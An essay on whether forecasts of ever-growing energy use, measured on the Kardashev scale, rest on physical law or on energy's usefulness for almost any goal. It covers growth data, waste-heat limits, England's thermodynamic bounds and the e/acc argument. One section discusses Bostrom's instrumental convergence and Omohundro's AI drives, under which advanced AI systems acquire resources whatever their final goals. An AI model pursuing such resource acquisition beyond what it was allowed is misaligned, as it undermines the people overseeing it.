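# Forecasts of ever-greater energy use: physical law or a means to almost any goal?

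## The Kardashev scale, free energy and the distinction between means and ends

The Kardashev scale ranks technological civilisations by whether they command the power of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet radio astronomer, proposed it in 1964 for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. People now often use it to discuss the far future, and many of them assume that a civilisation will climb the scale if it lasts long enough.

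The standard picture of a civilisation high on the scale is the Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and catches most of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson described the idea in 1960, and astronomers have not yet confirmed one. If a civilisation, or a machine acting on its own, ever builds one, will it do so because physical law compels it or because it needs the power for something?

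On the physical-law explanation, energy capture (bringing a source of energy under control) grows because a law of non-equilibrium physics, the physics of systems with energy flowing through them, favours it, largely regardless of what those capturing the energy want. On the instrumental explanation, capable agents acquire energy because it is useful for whatever they want. On the selection explanation, many civilisations may have been content with less energy but lost out to those that were not. Any of these could lead to the same result, a star enclosed to capture its energy. But each explanation depends on a different condition, and a forecast based on it fails if that condition does not hold.

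### Kardashev's three types

Kardashev had a practical problem. He wanted to know how much power an extraterrestrial civilisation could put into a radio transmitter, and so whether the telescopes of his day could pick it up. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, gives the types with Kardashev's own figures:

| Type | What the civilisation commands | Power |
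|---|---|---|
| I | about what humanity used in 1964 | 4 × 10¹² W |
| II | the output of its own star | 4 × 10²⁶ W |
| III | energy on the scale of its own galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ W |

Type I causes the most confusion. Popular accounts usually define it as using all the sunlight that reaches a planet, which for Earth is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, some forty thousand times Kardashev's figure. This definition came later, and its earliest known use, according to Gurses, dates from 1994. Nielsen (*What Kardashev Really Said*, 2014) points out that by the original wording, Earth was already close to Type I when Kardashev wrote and must be well past it by now.

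The astronomer Carl Sagan found the types too far apart to be of much use, since each step multiplies power by roughly ten billion. In 1973 he suggested decimals, with Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts, Type 1.1 at 10¹⁷ and so on. For a power P in watts, that spacing amounts to the formula

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. That is an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, or 19 terawatts. The base-10 logarithm of the wattage is 13.28, so K = (13.28 − 6)/10 ≈ 0.73. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026) uses a different data series and gets 20.16 terawatts for 2024, for which K also rounds to 0.73.

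Differences of that size barely change K because the scale is logarithmic. Doubling the world's power supply would add only 0.03. For the same reason, the remaining growth is larger than the decimals suggest. Reaching K = 1 would take about 500 times today's power, and matching the Sun's output would take about 20 trillion times.

Sagan's formula also settles an ambiguity that Kardashev left open. Kardashev defined Type II by the power of a civilisation's "own star", but stars vary greatly in brightness, and Ćirković (2015), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, notes that most in the Milky Way are dimmer than the Sun. A civilisation could also reach a star's power without using starlight. Wright, Griffith and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, describe one that draws its energy from a spinning black hole. By converting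 a mass equal to Jupiter's into energy at 40 per cent efficiency over five billion years, it would have about as much power as the Sun emits while leaving its own star uncovered. Sagan's formula depends only on the amount of power, whatever its source, which makes it convenient for forecasting how much power civilisations will control.

### Classification, forecast or aim

People use the scale in at least three ways, and an argument that works against one of them may leave the others alone.

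Ćirković defends the Kardashev scale as a classification. In his account, Kardashev meant it as a practical guide to what astronomers might find in a search, not as a theory of alien intelligence. Classifying civilisations by power made sense because power affects whether they can be detected. Read this way, the scale can be useful or clumsy but not false, just as the Beaufort scale for wind includes a number for hurricanes without implying that one is coming.

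The scale becomes a forecast when it is combined with an assumption about growth in energy use. Kardashev himself assumed a steady yearly increase and calculated when humanity would reach each type. Gurovich treats that assumption as a conjecture to test against the energy record. But in his chapter in Kaplan's collection *Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1971), Kardashev called the current exponential growth "a transient phase" that natural limits would restrain.

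Ćirković insists that the scale is a sorting device, but he also makes a forecast, saying that any reasonable projection takes humanity to Type 1 very soon by astronomical standards, barring a global catastrophe. He adds that the classification itself relies on the assumption that rising energy consumption is typical of civilisations everywhere, which is already most of the forecast. A more recent paper, *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026), goes further. It extends humanity's energy curve up to the output of the Sun and attributes the rise to a proposed law of physics.

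Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said more than once that he wants humans to become at least a Type II civilisation. The Scientific American column *What is the Kardashev scale, and can we climb it?* reports this and argues that it is a poor goal, because fusion could probably meet any need that anyone can now conceive of without a shell around the Sun, and because the scale leaves out art, society and self-understanding. The column adds that growth pursued for its own sake tends to look in nature like locusts or cancer. These are objections to the ambition, and they would count against the forecast of ever-greater energy use only if they also gave some reason to think that civilisations will heed them.

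The energy-capture forecast, in its general form, is that advanced civilisations or agents will control ever more power, up to that of stars and galaxies. Only the forecast is about what will happen, so only it needs something in the world to make it true.

### Free energy, and why capturing it differs from spending it

A fully charged phone battery holds about 50 kilojoules of energy. If the phone plays videos until the battery is empty, none of that energy disappears. Nearly all of it ends up in the air and walls of the room, which become very slightly warmer. But nobody can recharge the phone from the warmth of the room. The phone has used up free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work.

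Entropy is the quantity that keeps track of this loss. Roughly, it measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system would look the same from outside. Heat spread through a room can take vastly more arrangements than the same energy held in a battery's chemistry. The second law of thermodynamics says that the total entropy of an isolated system never falls, which is why the warm room does not refill the battery. For a system at the same temperature T as its surroundings, physicists write the free energy as

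F = U − TS

where U is the system's total internal energy and S its entropy. The drop in F between the full battery and the flat one is the most work that anyone could have got out of it.

Dissipation is the degrading of free energy into heat. The rate of dissipation divided by the temperature is the rate of entropy production. A phone that draws 3 watts in a room at 293 kelvin (20 °C) therefore produces about 0.01 joules per kelvin of entropy every second.

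The same accounting applies to a star. In Wright and colleagues' energy balance, the starlight a civilisation collects plus its energy from other sources equals the waste heat it radiates plus any other losses. A complete Dyson sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit would absorb all of its star's light and emit the same power as infrared radiation at about 250 kelvin. Since all the energy leaves again, the civilisation's gain is the work it does as hot, concentrated starlight turns into cool infrared.

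A civilisation dissipates as much energy as it captures only if it stores none of it. A charging phone captures free energy and dissipates very little, apart from the warmth of the charger, and a full phone left in a drawer will still hold most of that free energy a week later. Wright and colleagues explicitly leave storage out, assuming a steady state and ignoring the energy held in buildings, food and batteries. That is a fair assumption for their purpose, since an infrared telescope detects the heat a civilisation gives off but not the energy it has stored.

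Energy can be captured long before it is dissipated. Plants captured the energy in coal and oil hundreds of millions of years ago, and most of the dissipation is happening now. A civilisation could deliberately delay dissipation too, for example by drawing hydrogen out of its star and storing it. It would then control more free energy than before while its star burned less. Energy capture here means bringing a source of free energy under control, whether the owner then uses it or stores it. A physical law that favoured dissipation would give no reason to expect a civilisation to store energy in this way, but the usefulness of energy for almost any goal might.

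### Means and ends

Energy can be captured on a large scale without any agent intending it. By the estimate that Wright and colleagues use, photosynthesis on Earth turns sunlight into chemical energy at about 2 × 10¹⁴ watts, roughly ten times humanity's entire energy supply. So the scale of an energy supply alone cannot show that an agent gathered it for a reason. Describing such a reason requires some vocabulary from the philosophy of action.

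Someone who buys petrol to drive to a sister's wedding has an instrumental goal, because they want the petrol only to get there. Being at the wedding may be a final goal, wanted for its own sake, or it may serve a further goal, such as staying close to the family. Every such chain must end in a final goal. For most people electricity is plainly a means, but for someone who wanted humanity to climb the Kardashev scale for its own sake, capturing energy would be a final goal.

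Two theses about goals, both stated by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, matter for the forecast. The first is the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (Bostrom 2012, *The Superintelligent Will*). He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. One of his examples is a highly intelligent machine that wants only to calculate the decimal places of pi. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only that these combinations are possible, not that they are all equally likely or equally easy to build.

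Under the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. This makes advanced agents more predictable than orthogonality alone would suggest, since orthogonality allows that they might want anything. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument a few years earlier in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which described "drives" that would appear in advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracted them.

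Bostrom makes a more guarded claim. He calls an instrumental goal convergent if reaching it raises the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and he concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals. Acquiring resources is one of his main examples, because he argues that mature technology could make basic resources such as space, matter and free energy useful for almost any goal. Deciding whether that usefulness is enough to lead an agent to expand from one planet's supply to a star's requires a longer argument.

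Kardashev himself partly treated energy as a means. In his chapter in Kaplan's collection, he defined a highly developed civilisation by its drive to gather and use as much information as it can about its surroundings and itself. Information needs mass and energy to carry it, so a civilisation that wants to know more will need more of both. But Kardashev assumed that every advanced civilisation has this purpose, and if the orthogonality thesis is right, he had no grounds to. A highly intelligent mind could then want nothing except decimals of pi. The forecast would have to rest on something that this mind and a knowledge-seeker would both find worth having, rather than on a general desire for knowledge, and instrumental convergence is an attempt to supply it.

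### The claim in three parts

Put together, these ideas suggest a view of the energy-capture forecast that is attractive and easy to accept in one piece. It contains three claims:

1. The forecast follows from the usefulness of energy, and not from a physical law.
2. It therefore holds under almost any final goal.
3. It therefore says nothing about which final goal an agent has.

They come apart quite easily, and the two uses of "therefore" need checking.

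Even if agents capture energy because it is useful, perhaps only some goals keep requiring more of it. An agent that wants as many decimals of pi as possible can always use another computer, but one that wants a single garden kept in good order may have no use for a star's energy. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals and situations rather than all of them, so it allows exceptions of both kinds. Knowing that energy is useful doesn't tell us how many exceptions there are or how much energy the remaining goals require.

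Even if almost any final goal would lead a civilization to enclose its star in a Dyson sphere, some goals would not. If the gardeners would never have built one, then a Dyson sphere is evidence that its builders were not gardeners, or at least that they wanted something besides the garden. We would therefore learn something about them, though perhaps very little.

Refuting the instrumental explanation would not by itself show that energy capture reveals a civilisation's goals. If a law of physics drove every civilisation to enclose its star regardless of what it wanted, an observer who saw an enclosed star would still learn nothing about its builders' goals.

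This last claim is different from a limitation of the scale, though the two are easy to confuse. Gurovich complains, correctly, that a civilisation which wastes its energy gets the same Kardashev rating as one which puts the same power into sophisticated computation, because the scale measures only watts. But an observer of a real Dyson sphere would have more to go on than its wattage. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables. People who found it could tell that somebody had designed it well before they knew what it was for, because so many different purposes would call for cables like that. Whether they could work out its purpose would depend on what else they found, such as what the cables were connected to.

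## What the record of human energy use can forecast

Kardashev's 1964 paper put dates on his types. He assumed that a civilisation's power grows by 1 per cent a year, and calculated that humanity would reach Type II in about 3,200 years and Type III in about 5,800. The arithmetic is that of compound interest. Power that starts at P₀ and grows by a fraction r each year reaches P after

t = ln(P / P₀) / ln(1 + r)

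years. Type II is 10¹⁴ times the 4 × 10¹² watts he started from, so at 1 per cent the formula gives 3,240 years. Type III is 10²⁵ times the starting figure, which gives 5,785.

Kardashev's dates depend much more on the growth rate than on the starting figure. If he had misjudged humanity's power by a factor of ten, his dates would have moved by only about 230 years, whereas doubling the growth rate roughly halves the wait. His rate of 1 per cent a year was a cautious assumption rather than a measurement. Gurovich points out that the same paper cites a projection of 3 to 4 per cent a year for the following sixty years. At those rates humanity would reach Type II in roughly 820 to 1,090 years. Ćirković quotes Kardashev himself calling the paper's estimates "of no more than a tentative nature".

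### Sixty years of data and two curves

Those sixty years have now passed. Gurovich examined the world's primary energy use (the energy in fuels and other sources before anyone converts it) for each year from 1965 to 2024. It rose from 4.95 to 20.16 terawatts. Growth of 1 per cent a year would have brought it to only 8.9. The best-fitting growth rate was 2.01 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.94 to 2.08, so the 1 per cent assumption was too low and the 3 to 4 per cent projection too high.

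But a straight line that adds 0.244 terawatts every year fits the data equally well. Both account for 98.7 per cent of the variation. Gurovich also compared them on a standard score for how well a model should predict new data. The line scored 5.5 points better, but with a standard error of about 18, that difference is too small to show that either model is better.

Beyond the data the two curves separate quickly. Starting both from the 2024 figure gives:

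| | Straight line | Exponential at 2.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Power in 2060 | 29 TW | 42 TW |
| Power in 2100 | 39 TW | 93 TW |
| Power in 3000 | 260 TW | 6.7 billion TW |
| Time to match the Sun's output | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years | about 1,520 years |

The time in the bottom left corner is about 100,000 times the age of the universe. Gurovich's text gives roughly 3,500 years for the exponential, but that is the calendar date, 3547, which is about 1,500 years from now. Curves that fit the same sixty points equally well therefore put Type II either about 1,500 years away or after the death of the Sun.

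Gurovich calls the linear model's result absurd and takes it as a refutation of the model, but the result only implies that humanity will never match the Sun's output, which may be right. The linear and exponential models tied, so the comparison can't support Gurovich's description of the observed growth as slower than exponential. Energy use fell in some years, such as 2009 and 2020, which rules out a curve that rises every year but not an average growth rate with variation around it. The data do exclude Kardashev's 1 per cent growth rate, and replacing it with 2 per cent brings the forecast date for Type II nearer.

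The narrow interval around 2.01 per cent is also misleading, as Gurovich acknowledges. Years of fast growth tend to follow one another, so the sixty data points carry less information than sixty independent measurements. They also come from a single civilisation, while Kardashev's assumption was about civilisations in general. Counting wind, solar, hydro and nuclear power differently lowers the rate to 1.85 per cent.

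Growth in energy use shows some signs of having slowed. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024) note in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* that a 1975 projection assumed growth of 7 per cent a year, in line with the data at the time, whereas recent estimates are nearer 2 per cent. They suspect that people tend to expect exponential growth because of the boom that began in the 1950s.

A forecast based on the drivers of energy use might do better than one based on the curve alone. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *2060*, trained a machine-learning model on economic, population and climate data from 66 countries, then fed it official projections of the same variables. They got 928 to 940 exajoules for 2060, or about 29.5 terawatts, with use rising roughly in a straight line. That is very close to the line in the table, but much of the result comes from the economic projections, so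 it isn't independent evidence for the line. Their model, a random forest, also predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict that a country will use more energy than any country in those data. By 2060 the line and the exponential will differ by over 40 per cent, so it should be easy to tell which fits better. Even then, the better-fitting curve would have described only about a century of energy use.

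### How waste heat limits growth on a planet

An exponential would meet a limit on Earth long before it reached the Sun's output. Energy that people use ends up as heat, apart from whatever they store. A planet can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and to radiate more it has to get warmer. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, express this as a balance for each square metre of the surface:

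S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

The left side is the heat coming in. S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre for Earth), A is the fraction the planet reflects (about 0.3), and dividing by 4 spreads the light over a whole sphere. Q is the waste heat from technology. The right side is the heat going out, where T is the surface temperature, σ is a physical constant and τ allows for the greenhouse effect. If T₀ is the temperature without waste heat, the warming is

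ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1]

Today Q is about 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms Earth by roughly a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap nearly seventy times as much heat.

Balbi and Lingam use two danger marks. Ecological models suggest that a rapid warming of about 6 K could make biodiversity collapse worldwide. At about 42 K, water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere in such quantities that the planet starts losing its oceans to space. Putting both into the equation with Earth's figures, and asking when each of the two curves would get there, gives:

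| Warming | Power | Sagan's K | Exponential at 2.01% | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ W | 1.00 | about 310 years | about 43,000 years |
| 42 K | 8.8 × 10¹⁶ W | 1.09 | about 420 years | about 360,000 years |

Balbi and Lingam calculate that a planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth, if energy use grows by around 1 per cent a year. They put the highest level that a planet-bound civilisation can reach at K = 0.85 to 0.9. That looks too low by their own equation, because K = 0.9 is 10¹⁵ watts, or 2 watts for each square metre of Earth, which would warm the planet by only about 0.6 °C. A higher limit would only delay the end of exponential growth, because at 2 per cent a year power use increases tenfold in 115 years.

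For the same reason, better machines wouldn't help for long. If engineers cut waste heat to a tenth, growth would cancel the gain in the same 115 years. Solar power adds somewhat less heat than fuel, because the sunlight would have reached Earth anyway. But panels are usually darker than the ground they cover, so they absorb light that the planet would have reflected. Perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would heat Earth 30 per cent as much as fuel supplying the same power, which would delay 6 K of warming by about 60 years. Covering the whole planet with them would yield 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts (K = 1.12) and warm it by about 27 K.

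A civilisation could also shade its planet with particles in the upper atmosphere or screens in space. Balbi and Lingam mention this without pursuing it, but the limit can be calculated from their equation. At today's temperature, Earth radiates about 240 watts per square metre of energy absorbed from the Sun. If a civilisation blocked all sunlight and replaced it with waste heat, it could use up to about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts without warming the planet. Energy use growing at 2 per cent a year would reach that limit in about 430 years.

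The model is crude, with one temperature for a whole planet and no changes in clouds or ice. It gave 0.36 K of warming from waste heat over the United States and western Europe in 2100, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 K in detailed simulations. An error of that size moves the dates by a few decades at most.

Balbi and Lingam see three possible outcomes for a technological species: it keeps increasing its energy use and dies out, its energy use stops growing, or it moves its energy use off the planet. Only the third is compatible with a forecast that energy use will reach the output of a star.

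### Whether moving into space removes the limit

The ceiling on a planet's energy use is a limit on heat per square metre, so a civilisation that builds more radiating surface in space can use more power. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), the outer temperature of a Dyson sphere that uses its energy for computing depends only on the star's luminosity and the sphere's radius. Doubling the radius lowers the absolute temperature by about 30 per cent.

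A sphere around the Sun could make Earth too hot for life. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, concluded that life on Earth could survive a shell of silicon solar panels only if the shell lay outside Earth's orbit. Even then, Earth would warm. Thompson, in *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, puts the rise at 140 K for a large complete sphere.

But a partial sphere would do much less damage. Peters finds that one at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun could turn 4 per cent of the Sun's power into electricity while warming Earth by less than 3 K. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. Its output, 1.56 × 10²⁵ watts, is about 1.5 billion times the power that, used on the ground, would warm Earth by 6 K. If energy use followed the exponential, it would take about 1,360 years to exceed that output.

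So waste heat doesn't rule out stellar power if the civilisation uses the energy in space. Power beamed down to Earth would heat it just as a reactor on the ground would. The civilisation would also have to move its industry in time, within about three centuries at 2 per cent growth. Balbi and Lingam leave open whether a growing species would manage this before it damaged its planet too badly. They estimate that making another planet habitable could take up to 100,000 years, which would be far too slow, but industry doesn't need a habitable planet. Haqq-Misra and colleagues suggest using a "service world" such as Mercury, where there is no life to harm.

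### The limit set by starlight

Beyond the planet, the next ceiling is the amount of starlight within reach. Haqq-Misra and colleagues argue that Kardashev's types describe this ceiling and should not be read as a prediction. They call it the luminosity limit. For a civilisation that can draw on resources out to a radius of R metres, they approximate the most energy it could get from starlight in a year, in joules, as

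E ≈ 10¹³·⁴ × R^1.5

They fitted the formula to a planet at one end and the observable universe at the other, so it is only a rough guide in between. They add that the second law of thermodynamics always keeps a civilisation somewhat below the limit. That is true of the work a civilisation can do, but the law doesn't stop a complete Dyson sphere from catching all of a star's light.

A civilisation could spread a long way without using much more energy. Haqq-Misra and colleagues plot ten scenarios for humanity a thousand years from now. An earlier project had built them by combining political, economic, social and technological conditions and discarding inconsistent combinations. Energy use ranges from a twentieth of today's to about 17,000 times today's, and only one scenario passes the planetary level. In another, civilisation extends from Venus to Neptune on about a third more energy than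 people use now. The scenarios carry no probabilities. All ten also keep humans as a single species and preserve Earth's biosphere in some form, which Haqq-Misra and colleagues acknowledge may bias them towards modest energy use. Kardashev-style forecasts usually assume growth in both territory and power, but the scenarios illustrate that either can grow without much growth in the other.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues also sketch five longer trajectories. In pure exploration, a civilisation spreads without using more energy, and in pure exploitation it uses more energy without spreading. In a third trajectory, it does both while staying below the luminosity limit. In the other two, it exceeds that limit by consuming the matter of stars instead of collecting their light. An "early stellivore" does this before it has spread far, and a "late stellivore" spreads through the galaxy first. Stars have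 plenty of matter to consume, since the Sun will radiate less than a thousandth of its mass-energy in its ten billion years of steady burning. The researchers propose looking for stellivores among known pairs of stars in which one draws matter from the other, but ordinary astrophysics already accounts for such pairs.

Distance also limits growth beyond one star. At 2 per cent a year, a civilisation that had just captured the Sun's whole output would need a second Sun's worth 35 years later and a galaxy's worth within about 1,300 years, but the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across. Kardashev's date for Type III has the same problem, since nothing that left Earth in 1964 could be more than 5,800 light-years away after 5,800 years. Such a date could be right only if the civilisation burned matter much faster than stars do. Balbi and Lingam cite estimates of ten million to a billion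 years for settling the galaxy, so a civilisation may well be able to reach power on that scale, but not as soon as exponential growth would require.

### Why a trend is not an explanation

Gurovich treats the energy record, waste heat and the luminosity limit as three independent arguments that Dyson spheres are unlikely, and suggests they may explain why searches for the spheres' heat have confirmed none. The first argument is weak as long as a line and an exponential fit the record equally well. The second applies to growth on a planet. The third limits how much starlight a civilization could collect, but gives no reason not to collect it. Gurovich concedes that expansion beyond Earth could restore exponential growth.

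Whether energy use would keep growing depends on why it has been growing, and annual totals are poor evidence of the cause. World population rose about 2.4-fold between 1965 and 2024, while energy use per person rose by only about two-thirds. If population was the main driver, growth should slow as population levels off. In Zhang and colleagues' model, national income was by far the strongest predictor, more than six times as influential as population. But they note that researchers still dispute whether income drives energy use or energy use drives income. In some rich countries, total energy use has already stopped rising.

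One would expect a fourfold rise in energy use over sixty years if a physical law favoured dissipation, but also if firms and states that used less energy kept losing to those that used more, or if billions of people each found more energy useful for their own purposes. Growth would continue under different conditions in each case, and those conditions could end next year even if the figures up to 2024 show no sign of it.

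## Whether thermodynamics requires ever-greater energy capture

The second law of thermodynamics, which every civilisation has to obey, fixes only the direction in which total entropy changes. It sets no speed for the change, so it does not by itself drive energy use upwards.

### What the second law leaves open

A lump of coal can lie in a cellar for centuries, surrounded by oxygen, without burning. The second law allows it to burn, because burning would raise total entropy. But oxygen reacts with carbon only when molecules collide hard enough to break existing bonds, and at room temperature almost none do. The speed of a reaction depends on barriers like this one, which are the subject of chemical kinetics. A match gets the coal over the barrier, but the second law allows the coal to burn with or without the match.

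The second law also doesn't determine who captures the energy. Sunlight that falls on bare rock becomes heat within moments. If it falls on a solar panel that powers a computer, it becomes heat slightly later, after doing some work. As long as the panel reflects as much light as the rock did, the entropy produced is nearly the same.

A Dyson sphere would substantially increase entropy production. Sunlight leaves the Sun at about 5,800 kelvin, and the sphere would emit the same power as radiation at a few hundred kelvin, which carries more than ten times as much entropy. Without the sphere, most of that light would cross nearly empty space for billions of years without degrading. Both futures satisfy the second law. A lifeless shell of black dust of the same size and temperature would produce just as much entropy as the sphere.

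So an argument from thermodynamics to the energy-capture forecast still needs a reason why entropy should rise faster rather than slower, and a reason why civilisations should be what speeds it up.

### The Crooks relation and England's bound

The best-known attempt to fill the first gap draws on the work of Jeremy England, a physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He started from a formula that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates it with billiards. A ball rolls across the table and stops, because friction has turned its energy of motion into heat in the cloth. The laws of motion also allow the reverse, in which the atoms of the cloth happen to push together and set the ball rolling. The Crooks relation gives the odds:

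P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(Q / kT)

Q is the heat that the process releases into its surroundings, T is their temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy per molecule. The surroundings must be a heat bath, meaning that they are large enough to stay at the same temperature. If the ball gives up one joule in a room at 293 kelvin, Q/kT is about 2.5 × 10²⁰. The forward process is then more likely than its reverse by a factor of e raised to that power.

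The relation compares the odds of a process with the odds of its reversal. It doesn't compare the odds of two different processes, and it doesn't make the forward process likely. Burning coal releases a great deal of heat, so burnt coal practically never turns back into coal and oxygen, but that doesn't make a lump of coal in a cellar catch fire.

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, extended the relation from exact arrangements of atoms to conditions that an observer can recognise, such as "one bacterium in a broth" (call it I) and "two bacteria in a broth" (call it II). With entropy measured in units of k, his result is

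Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln [ P(I→II) / P(II→I) ]

Q is now the average heat released on the way from I to II, and ΔS is the change in entropy inside the system, including the broth. P(I→II) is the chance that one bacterium becomes two in a given time, and P(II→I) is the chance that two become one in the same length of time, with the second turning back into the food it came from. The left side is the total entropy produced. If the two chances were equal, the right side would be zero and the formula would reduce to the second law. The right side grows as the reverse change becomes less likely relative to the forward one, so a change that is harder to undo must produce more entropy.

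England then applied this to a simple replicator that copies itself at a rate g and falls apart at a rate δ:

q/kT + Δs ≥ ln (g/δ)

Here q is the heat released in making one copy, and Δs is the internal entropy change. A replicator that produces 10 units of entropy per copy can therefore copy itself at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as fast as it decays. England concluded that, with durability and internal entropy held fixed, a replicator that gives off more heat has the potential to grow faster.

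England applied the bound to a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour. Its bonds have a half-life of about four years in water, which puts the minimum heat at 7 kilocalories per mole, and the copying reaction supplies about 10. DNA's bonds last about 30 million years, so the minimum for DNA would be 16, and the same reaction could not make DNA double in an hour. For the bacterium *E. coli*, he estimated that the heat it gives off when it divides is less than six times the minimum.

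None of this implies that matter tends toward greater dissipation. The bound sets a minimum for entropy production, which is no more a reason to exceed it than the minimum fuel for a flight is a reason for an airline to burn more. England pointed out that a replicator can also raise its maximum growth rate by being simpler or less durable. Because the bound restricts only the ratio g/δ, net growth (g − δ) can increase without limit for the same entropy production, provided that copies also fall apart faster. He added that the bound might allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster while producing the same heat, and that slow steps in its chemistry probably limit its growth far more.

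Even the minimum may not apply to the growth and decay of replicators. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general inequality but rejects this use of it. The bound requires that decay turn a replicator back into exactly the ingredients it came from. Suppose that a molecule X copies itself by converting an ingredient A, so that X + A becomes 2X. The true reverse needs two X molecules to meet, so its rate rises with the square of the population, whereas England's δ is a fixed rate for each replicator. X could instead turn directly back into A, but then A must also turn directly into X. Thermodynamics requires that if direct decay outpaces the reverse of copying by some factor, direct formation outpaces copying by the same factor, so X is no longer a self-replicator in any useful sense.

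Real replicators usually decay into something other than their raw materials. A bacterium that dies leaves a dead cell and doesn't restore the sugar and oxygen it used. Kolchinsky used the observed death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, in the bound and got a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy for each division. England's estimate of the actual figure was 3.3 × 10¹¹, over 40 billion times as much. The minimum is less than the dissipation from splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's everyday fuel. England had used a much rarer event than cell death, the breaking of every protein bond in the cell, so his minimum was much closer to the actual heat.

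The dispute is about what England's bound applies to, not the underlying physics. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived the relation behind the bound in a different way and judged that it rests on serious physical ideas.

### Dissipative adaptation

A physical-law explanation needs a comparison between different futures, and England's later work with two colleagues attempts one. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider a system that starts in condition I while an outside force keeps doing work on it. It could end up in condition II or condition III. Using the Crooks relation for each, they write the odds as

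ln [ P(I→II) / P(I→III) ] = Δ ln Ω + ln [ P(II→I) / P(III→I) ] + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

where each Δ is the value for II minus the value for III, and the reverse chances are for running back along the likely routes.

| Term | What it compares | Which outcome it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Δ ln Ω | The number of microscopic arrangements in each outcome | The one with more arrangements |
| ln [ P(II→I) / P(III→I) ] | The chance of each outcome running back to the start | The one that reverts more easily |
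| ΔΨ | The average heat released on the way, divided by kT | The one that releases more |
| ΔΦ | How much that heat varies between routes | The one with less variation |

Dissipation therefore makes an outcome more likely if the other terms stay the same. Perunov and colleagues imagine dividing all possible arrangements into parcels of equal size, each equally easy to reach. They expect the heat released on the way to each parcel to vary widely. If so, the system should tend to end up in arrangements it reached by reliably absorbing and dissipating work.

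However, the terms seldom stay the same. Burning a kilogram of coal releases about 30 megajoules, which adds some 7 × 10²⁷ to Ψ. If that were the only term, the coal would be overwhelmingly more likely to burn than to stay unburnt. But burnt coal is also vastly less likely to revert, and the reversal term almost cancels the gain. The remainder depends on the barrier to ignition, which can't be inferred from the amount of heat released. Using the equation therefore requires knowing the kinetics, which are usually enough to predict the outcome without it.

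The idea still has a plausible mechanism. An outside force can push a system over a barrier that it would rarely cross through random thermal motion alone. If the system then dissipates the energy, it has none left to go back. Over time it may settle into arrangements shaped by that force. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* works this out for random hopping between energy levels, and *Drive-specific adaptation in disordered mechanical networks of bistable springs* (2019) describes a simulated network of springs that became especially stable under the particular shaking it had undergone.

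But such a system need not end up absorbing more energy. Researchers have used "dissipative adaptation" both for systems whose energy absorption rises and for systems in which it falls, according to the study of springs. Absorption can fall because a system in an arrangement that absorbs a lot of work keeps getting shaken into new arrangements until it reaches one that absorbs little, and then it stays there. Since absorption can rise or fall, dissipative adaptation alone can't support a forecast of ever-greater energy capture.

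### From England's physics to the "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, and artificial intelligence in particular, to advance as fast as possible. Its best-known physical argument appears in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. In outline it runs:

1. Life arose through dissipative adaptation, in which matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings and so to preserve and copy itself.
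2. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy and convert it into more entropy.
3. More replicators use up free energy faster, which is why life replicates, and evolution is a special case of the same principle.
4. Intelligence is a quicker version of it, which lets living things spot patterns that help them acquire resources.
5. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism directs energy towards the growth of civilisation.
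6. There is therefore a thermodynamic bias towards greater and smarter civilisations that find and use free energy on ever larger scales, most of it beyond the solar system.

Jezos calls this bias the "will of the universe" and urges people to follow it, but whether they should is a separate question.

Step 2 contains nearly all the argument's physics. Its exponential comes from the Crooks relation, where it measures how much more likely a process is than its own reversal, but Jezos uses it to compare different futures. That comparison requires the longer equation, which has four terms, and step 2 includes only one of them, dissipation.

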